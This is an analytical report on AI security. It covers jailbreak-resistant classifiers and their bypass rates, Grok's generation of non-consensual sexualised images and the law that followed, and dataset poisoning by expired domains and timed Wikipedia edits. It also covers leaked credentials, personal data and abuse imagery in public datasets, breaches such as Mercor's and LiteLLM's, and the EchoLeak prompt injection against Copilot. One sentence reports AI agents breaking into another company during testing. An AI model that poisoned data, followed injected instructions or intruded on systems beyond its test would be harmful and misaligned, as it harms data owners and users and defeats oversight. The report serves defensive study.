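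A more practical version focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system with classifiers refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 14% is a poor result for refusal training, although the model would presumably refuse a far larger share of requests that didn't disguise their purpose.

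Testing also found a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A company that buys a good filter should therefore test the finished product as well as the filter.

Later testers found ways past this design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. To reduce the cost, they added a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces while answering. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the final score is

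z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In the table, a high-risk bypass is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computing, earlier design = 100% | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
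| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the earlier filter added, so if that filter added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk bypass, which didn't work on every one of the eight questions. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would have been about 12%. At the two-classifier system's rate, that chance would have been 48%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, but the results are compatible with little or no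 improvement over the two-classifier system. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe the 0.05% refusal rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% in the earlier study. But their version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the difference has some cause other than the new design. A rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 requests, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Scientists probably receive most of the wrongful refusals, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

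Anthropic designed and scored all these tests itself, and they cover only one narrow field. Their measure of success also suits weapons instructions better than other outputs. Someone building a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, so a filter that leaves gaps in the instructions can still prevent harm, whereas a single leaked salary or abusive image is harmful as soon as it appears.

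### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025, the company then called xAI released tools for creating and editing images to all users of its chatbot, Grok. Grok also has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress the people in the photographs, some of whom were children.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Most of those people appeared to be women, and an image-recognition model classified 2% as 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about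 23,000 of children.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls those 23,000 images child sexual abuse material. That is a legal category, and a statistical estimate can't establish that each image belongs in it. Neither study provides a block rate, because outsiders don't know how many requests Grok refused. But both show that the safeguards failed on a very large scale with ordinary users, most of whom probably had no special skill at getting round them.

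After the backlash in January, X allowed only paying subscribers to edit images on the social network. Virginia later said in a complaint that Grok's separate app and website remained free and could produce even more graphic images, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*. Payment makes a user easier to trace, but it does not show that the person in a photograph has consented. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok continued to make sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

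Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties in question, which include assessing the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to a service. Ofcom reported in October that it had gathered extensive evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. It had not yet issued a provisional finding.

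Engagement with the regulator led the developer to stop people from using the standalone Grok service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes, and later to block pornographic images for users with UK internet addresses. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is also investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had reached no decision by early December.

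Virginia and Oregon sued the company and its affiliates on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general as claiming that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" of a plan to attract users. The company replies that it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. No court has ruled on these claims. Virginia's investigators say that shortly before the lawsuit, Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images for a test account without asking about consent. If they are right, the problem remained after nearly a year of attention from regulators.

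Leaving the victims' photographs out of the training data would have made little difference, because users supplied the photographs themselves. A model could also learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary holiday pictures. Removing pornography from the training data might make explicit nudity harder to produce, but preventing the non-explicit images required checking the request, the supplied photograph or the generated image.

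### The law in December 2026

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system in the EU that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

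The ban covers apps made for undressing people and, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes*, also services without sufficient protection against such use, while lawful nudity remains legal. A developer of a general image tool therefore needs to be able to show that its safeguards work. The standard for sufficient protection is less clear, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

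Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* says the ban on intimate images covers an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities. Many of Grok's pictures of people in swimwear may fall outside that description. The digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz objects that having to show that the person is identifiable makes protection harder for victims to obtain.

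On the first day of the EU's ban, people there could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing about undressing apps on their services.

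In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to take steps to prevent people from seeing illegal intimate images and to remove them quickly. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks to adopt measures against the spread of such images. But the Act does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of images in the standalone Grok service. A threat model for a UK product therefore has to distinguish between making an image and sharing it.

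The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Virginia and Oregon rely on their consumer protection laws instead, arguing that the companies misled users about safety. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation.

These rules mainly concern intimate images. If the company's assistant invented an accusation against Ben, data protection and defamation law would be more relevant.

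### Training data or deployment controls

Some researchers would start by removing the relevant material from the training data, because filters and refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the model, where someone could recover it. O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Their argument is especially strong for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't make users keep a filter or accept later corrections.

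Others think that removing harmful examples from training data can make a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained with it. Both teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from Maini's team, those trained on filtered data didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered data.

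O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the experiments tried to remove different things. The steps in a laboratory procedure are precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents probably won't learn them. Insulting someone takes no specialised knowledge, and a model can learn how to do it from almost any large collection of human writing. This explanation fits the evidence well, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on a leading model.

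Deployment controls are also easier to correct than filters on pretraining data. If Anthropic finds that its filter blocks ordinary chemistry homework, it can change the list of topics and retrain a small classifier. A developer who removed too much chemistry before pretraining has to train the main model further, and until that is done, even users with a good reason to ask can't get that knowledge from the model.

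Data removal should come first for downloadable models and hazardous science, since it is the only control in these tests that withstood long fine-tuning. Deployment controls matter more for abusive images and invented claims about people, because the model can produce these from ordinary knowledge or from what the user supplies. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argues in Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* that removing content after the harm "is not nearly enough". An image tool needs to block an abusive picture before anyone sees it, because the person in it can't undo its publication.

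## Measurements of public datasets

Anyone can download a public dataset, so researchers can look for access failures in real training data. They can measure how much of a dataset strangers could change, or how much private or illegal material it exposes. These measurements usually can't show that anyone exploited these failures, or that a model learned from the exposed material.

### Expired web addresses

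Many image datasets are only tables of web addresses and captions, which saves the publisher the cost and legal risk of distributing billions of images. Users download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its images. The official guidance warns of this attack, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls it split-view poisoning. It is a write failure because the attacker can change part of the dataset without the publisher's permission. The attacker controls only the images, since the captions are fixed in the table.

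The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. The table gives their results for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Minimum share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
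|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but COYO-700M already had some that could be bought when it was released, because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

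To find out whether anyone still downloads these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. They counted more than 800 downloads, and an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned any of them. The researchers served no images. They tested the possible effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images per target, with the captions unchanged, made a newly trained model mislabel six of ten chosen pictures.

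The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, the only one that had changed hands and served different images belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The evidence from LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the about 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image.

### Why hashes reject innocent changes

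The hash check that the agencies recommend prevents split-view poisoning, but it also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons. If a site's owner shrinks a picture or saves it in a newer format, the file's hash changes, just as it would if an attacker had replaced the picture.

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of a strict hash check on CC-3M, because they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected 62% of the available images, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attack because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

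Six of the datasets now come with hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Three later datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came out without hashes even though the attack was already public. Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them.

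The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. Their reply is the stronger point for a threat model, because a known remedy does not protect people who don't use it.

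Nobody appears to have repeated the survey of buyable domains. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) has the closest later figures, from downloading a random sample of DataComp CommonPool, a table of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. In April 2025, about two years after the table's publishers had downloaded every image, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed. More than half of the failures were on sites where none of the sampled images loaded. Some of those sites had only blocked the download program or added a login page, so the share of domains that an attacker could buy must be smaller.

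### Copying Wikipedia at a known time

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but its editors usually undo vandalism quickly. Developers train on snapshots, the complete copies Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. A program makes each snapshot by copying the pages in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied. The false text then stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from Wikipedia minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. It is also a write failure, because the edit bypasses the review that normally makes open editing safe.

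The researchers estimated the attack's success rate without making any edits themselves. Using past snapshots, they could usually predict when the program would copy a page to within about half an hour. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the page, or so early that an editor removes it first. Using cautious assumptions about timing, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into a snapshot of the English Wikipedia if attackers timed them to best balance these two risks.

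Carlini and colleagues also describe this as the share of Wikipedia's documents that an attacker could poison. Poisoning that share would require editing every article, which they acknowledge editing limits and bans would probably prevent. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit reaches the snapshot, about one in 15. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 3,800 edits to get 250 altered pages into a snapshot. In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger.

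Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of the share that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Copying a smaller Wikipedia takes less time and proceeds at a steadier pace, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets in languages other than English also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, which adds to their exposure.

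Wikipedia could make the timing unpredictable by copying pages in random order. If vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and the copying takes 24 hours, the chance that the program reaches a page while it is altered is

2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

so about 90% of altered pages would be clean again when the program copied them, or would not yet have been altered. The remaining 10% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the attack itself, but the two figures aren't comparable. The researchers chose assumptions that kept the 6.5% low, while the 10% uses a simple average. Together they don't show how much random copying would help.

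The case for a delay is clearer. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. In the edit history, about 50% of reversals came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot to a fifth. Neither change would stop an edit too subtle for editors to notice. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

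### Working credentials in public data

A public dataset can contain credentials for a private one. A credential, such as a password or an access token, is text that a person or program presents to sign in, and in many systems anyone who has it gets the rights that go with it. Suppose Ben pastes a script containing the finance database's password into a support request, and the company later publishes its support requests as training data. A stranger who reads the request can then sign in to the database and, if the account is allowed to, change the figures, so a read failure has led to a write failure.

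Truffle Security, a firm that sells software for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports that the 187 million files contained 221,303 different working credentials across 6,003 datasets. The firm checked that the credentials worked by signing in with them. To judge what a credential gave access to, it looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database, and says it read no database rows, downloaded no files and changed nothing.

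The firm benefits if people think leaked credentials are common. However, a successful sign-in is much better evidence than text that merely looks like a password, and Hugging Face saw the findings before publication. Neither is an independent check of the total.

Some of the credentials let the holder change things that other people use:

| Credential | Number | What the holder could change |
|---|---|---|
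| Docker Hub tokens that can upload | 318 | Packaged software that others download and run |
| Hugging Face tokens with write access | 237 | Models or datasets, depending on the account |
| GitHub tokens with full write access | 223 | Source code |

Together these make up only about 0.35% of the total, although many of the cloud keys and database logins probably allow changes too. The Hugging Face tokens pose the most direct risk to training data, because someone who finds one in a public dataset may be able to use it to poison another dataset.

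Most of the exposed databases were probably unimportant. The firm found 8,594 working database logins, many for databases whose names suggested tutorials or hobby projects. The median MongoDB installation held 2.8 megabytes, though the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Ayrey also claims that one credential gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. That claim deserves caution until Ayrey publishes the details, which are promised for a later post.

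Somebody pasted code containing a working key for Amazon's cloud service into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a published collection of chatbot conversations, and other people made about 18 copies of the collection. Deleting one copy would have left the rest, so the owner of a leaked key has to cancel it.

In an earlier scan of the Common Crawl web archive, Truffle Security found 11,908 working keys and passwords. According to The Stack, developers had often written them directly into the code of public web pages. The firm doesn't blame the archive, which had only copied what those sites published. Neither scan measured how many strangers had used the credentials, or whether any model had memorised them.

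### Personal documents in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues searched a 0.1% sample of CommonPool, or 12.8 million pairs of images and captions, for personal information. They used one program to read text inside the images and another to flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers. Many flags were wrong, so they counted a document only after confirming it by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, birth certificates and US social security numbers.

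They made their most careful count for résumés, a category in which they included cover letters. A keyword search led to 3,634 images that they could download, and 805 of these showed a legible document that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found an online profile or news story that matched the document in at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a university. Scaling up by 1,000 gives 168,000 in the whole dataset. The random error in a count of 168 is about √168, or 13, and the researchers allowed roughly two and a half times that in each direction:

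(168 ± 32) × 1,000 = 136,000 to 200,000

The headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of this range. The true number is probably higher, because the keyword search missed some résumés and the count excluded people without a public profile. Some of the 168 listed a home address, a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

To protect people, CommonPool's download program blurs every face that a detection program found, unless the user turns blurring off. In the publishers' test, the detector missed about 9% of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million images in the full dataset show faces it missed.

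Not all of this is clearly a read failure. A photograph of somebody's credit card almost certainly is one. But a person who puts a résumé online has let everyone read it, and a publisher can fairly say that the dataset only points to public pages. Hong and colleagues reply that the person meant the résumé for employers, and that one document among billions of pages is hard to find until someone collects it with others. The EU's GDPR protects personal data even when it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of what people have made public themselves.

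The person in a document may also have had no say in its publication. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so an owner who deleted the original could still leave a copy online. Site owners who later decide to block access to their images have a similar problem. About 4% of the whole sample, or 19% of the links that failed in 2025, failed because the site refused access. CommonPool's table still contains the captions and addresses of those images, and people who downloaded the images earlier may still have them.

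People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times. Few companies disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any widely used commercial model was trained on these documents.

### Suspected child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a table of 5.8 billion image links. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, written for the Stanford Internet Observatory, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that can recognise known abuse images and similar versions of them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped validate the matches, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training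 data* (2023).

The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that researchers searched more than 32 million entries in the dataset and confirmed 1,008 CSAM images, a count they called "a significant undercount". The dataset had a write failure, because its collection process accepted pictures from anyone who could publish on the web and its filters missed these images. It also had a read failure, because it gave every user links to images that nobody should be able to see.

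LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) says that child protection organisations supplied more than 16 million hashes of known images and links. LAION compared these with hashes of its own dataset, which it had computed in March 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning. It found the suspected images without opening any of them, and removed 2,236 links.

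LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images in the original dataset, and says that many of the links probably no longer worked. The number can be an upper bound only for images that the lists could identify. The lists couldn't identify abuse images that nobody had reported, and an exact hash doesn't match a known image that someone has resized.

LAION's own figures suggest that the two child protection organisations' lists missed many of the removed links. Those lists accounted for at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, almost half, matched only the much shorter list that Thiel had supplied from his search. His search covered less than 1% of the dataset, so there is little reason to assume that the two methods together found everything.

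Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the models were trained directly on child abuse images. The dataset's contents make that likely for a model whose developers downloaded the affected links while they still worked. But the number of these images in the dataset can't show how much they contributed to a model's ability to produce similar ones, because a model might also combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. To measure the contribution, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without the images, which they couldn't lawfully do in most countries.

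The cleaned release is also restricted to users who give their affiliation and agree to use it for research. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, anyone with an old copy could have found them by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links, most of them harmless. It encourages people with old copies to delete everything that is missing from the new version, but it cannot make them do so. The Stanford team scanned only LAION's dataset for its report, as Fortune (2023) points out, so other public datasets may contain such images too.

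## Incident reports

Much of the detail in incident reports comes from parties with a stake in the story, such as a company that wants to keep its customers or a gang that wants a ransom, so it matters who has confirmed each detail. The five incidents in the table involved quite different mistakes.

| Incident | Store | Access that failed | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
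| Mercor, March 2026 | Systems of a company that supplies training data | Read, possibly write | Fixed versions of outside software |
| Meta, June 2026 | Records of employees' activity, collected for AI training | Read, inside the company | An access control list naming only the people who needed the records |
| 302.ai, August 2026 | Customers' chat logs, images and documents | Read | A block on public access to the storage |
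| Microsoft AI research, 2023 | Published models and backups of staff computers | Read and write | A read-only link to one folder |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Internal data available to an office assistant | Read, through the assistant | A block on sending data to outside addresses |

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). A break-in at such a supplier can expose several competing developers at once, even if the attacker never accesses their own computers.

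The intruder got in through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used to check its own software. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the project suspects that this gave them the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. These versions searched each computer for passwords and cloud keys and sent what they found to the attackers.

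Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to the people affected, confirms that an intruder accessed some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The conclusions Mercor (2026) published the same day are much narrower than what the attackers, plaintiffs and journalists have claimed.

| Subject | Mercor's account | What others have claimed |
|---|---|---|
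| Amount of data | No figure | As much as four terabytes |
| People affected | "A very limited subset" of nearly five million specialists | More than 40,000 people |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Several developers' training methods may have leaked |
| Effect on business | All frontier laboratories have increased their work with Mercor | Meta has stopped working with Mercor |

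The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) divides it into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, based on court filings and the hackers' claims. The article presents the total as Mercor's finding, but Mercor's statements don't support that. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but can't show how much.

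The two accounts of how many people the breach affected may both be true. The figure of 40,000 comes from a lawsuit and is 0.8% of five million, which a company could fairly call a very limited subset. Mercor faced at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims.

The most valuable material for the developers would be the methods behind the data, such as how they select examples and how they want people to label them. A rival could use these methods without the data. Mercor attributes the limited impact to many customers working on their own platforms. That makes a large loss less likely, but even a very limited leak could include one important set of instructions.

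Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. Meta later said it had ended the relationship after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The headline of Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) also presents Meta as a lost customer. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Mercor's claim about all frontier laboratories, unless Mercor excluded Meta.

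Nobody has reported that the intruder changed any training data. But Mercor's letter and public statement describe only what the intruder took, and the malware searched for database passwords and cloud keys, which often let someone change data as well as read it. In *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned examples were enough to bias a model on one task. A customer would therefore want to compare the data it received from Mercor after 24 March with copies or hashes from before that date, and to inspect anything new.

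Specifying the exact version of every outside library, known as pinning, would probably have prevented the breach. LiteLLM's official packaged edition pinned the software it relied on, and the attack didn't affect its users. Anyone who had stayed on an earlier version was also safe. But pinning delays security fixes until somebody approves them. Least privilege would have helped on a computer that installed the malware, because the attackers could steal only the keys they found there.

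Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) lists an upload at 10:39 UTC and a quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check. A company investigating its own exposure should use the longest of these periods, since checking a few more hours of records takes little extra work.

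### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its packaged releases. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October the new system "built, signed and published" another malicious version. A signature check couldn't have exposed the fault because the signature was valid, just as Ana's would be on a list that included a poisoned letter. Pinning would have worked again, because the earlier versions were clean.

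The cause was a key that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed at the time and removed the file but never cancelled the key. As with the credentials in public datasets, deleting the file left the key valid. In October an attacker used it to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, where they found a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories.

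LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers can no longer steal one. That change alone wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the release system from using that system to sign malicious software.

LiteLLM also reported a fault in March 2026 that was unrelated to either attack. Customers can attach their own filters to the software, and some of these returned the entire request in their results. LiteLLM then logged these results, including the keys that users had sent with their requests. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys. A company that adds a filter to protect its data should therefore check what the filter records and who can read it.

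### Stores left open by mistake

Meta exposed training data to its own staff without any attack. In April 2026, it started the Model Capability Initiative, which collected detailed records of employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026). Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data to the whole company (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*, 2026).

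A record of someone's work can be as sensitive as anything they open. If the company with the staff assistant recorded Chloe's screen while she wrote a disciplinary letter, the recording would need the same protection as the personnel set. The all-documents rule wouldn't catch a mistake like Meta's, because it depends on the access control lists being correct.

302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to many companies' models through one account, left its storage open to anyone on the internet. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio took up most of the space, but the files also included more than 144,000 chat logs. Some of these contained home addresses, birth dates and contact details. Others came from the customer support chatbot of a company that makes sex dolls. That chatbot's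 users had probably never heard of 302.ai, so they had little chance to judge whether it would protect their messages.

Cybernews' researchers found the store on 2 August, told the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that it was closed. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* calls this a prompt response, but four weeks is not prompt. The company didn't reply to the researchers. They have no evidence that anyone else copied the files, but this is weak reassurance because the best evidence would be in the company's access logs. How long the store had been open is also unknown, as is whether strangers could change the files as well as read them. Write access would matter a great deal if 302.ai or one of its customers later used the stored logs for fine-tuning.

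A setting that blocks public access to the whole storage account, whatever the permissions on individual folders, would probably have prevented the leak. Deleting old logs would have reduced the damage by leaving fewer conversations to steal.

In June 2023, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz discovered that Microsoft's AI research division had published a link that opened an entire cloud storage account, which held 38 terabytes. The division had meant the link only for downloading some image-recognition models. The account also contained backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

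The link also let anyone change or delete the files. An attacker could have replaced one of the models with a tampered version, and other researchers would have downloaded it from an official Microsoft address. The danger was greater because opening a file in the models' format can run code hidden inside it. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, and said the link had exposed no customer data. Wiz showed that the access existed but didn't claim anyone had misused it.

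The link itself granted access, so anyone who had it could use it, and administrators had no list of users to review. Microsoft's researchers first set it to expire in 2021, then extended it to 2051. A read-only link to the folder of models would have prevented both the theft and the tampering. If the researchers had published signed hashes of the models elsewhere, users could have detected a replaced model even with this link in place.

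### EchoLeak and the recipient nobody counted

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and documents. An outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put confidential text into its answer in a form that the employee's software would send to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

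Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it before Aim Security published. It also said the flaw had affected no customers. Aim Security's demonstration is good evidence that the attack worked, but outsiders can't check whether anyone had used it earlier.

A check on the employee's own permissions would have passed, as in Bhatt and colleagues' example of the email assistant. A check on every recipient would also have passed if it counted only the people in the conversation, because she was the only one. The company would also have to count any outside address the answer could reach. Outsiders may not read the internal documents, so Copilot would have to leave them out or lose its ability to contact the address. Blocking the contact is usually better because the employee can still get her answer.

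A stricter design would treat the author of every retrieved document as a possible recipient, so a customer's email could never enter the model's input alongside next year's budget. This would stop more kinds of attack, including ones that persuade the employee to forward the answer, but the assistant could no longer compare a customer's complaint with the company's internal records for Ana.

The intruder may also be an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. CNA's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* mentions several such breaches, including this one.

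### Attempts to poison working systems

The clearest confirmed attempts at training-data poisoning targeted Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from the messages that users mark as spam or as legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, reported at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google could see these attempts because the false reports came from accounts on its own service, whereas a developer that copies text from the web has much less information about the people who wrote it.

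People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as another case of data poisoning. Users led it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. But Tay would also repeat messages on request, which produced some of its worst posts, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour resulted from poisoned learning.

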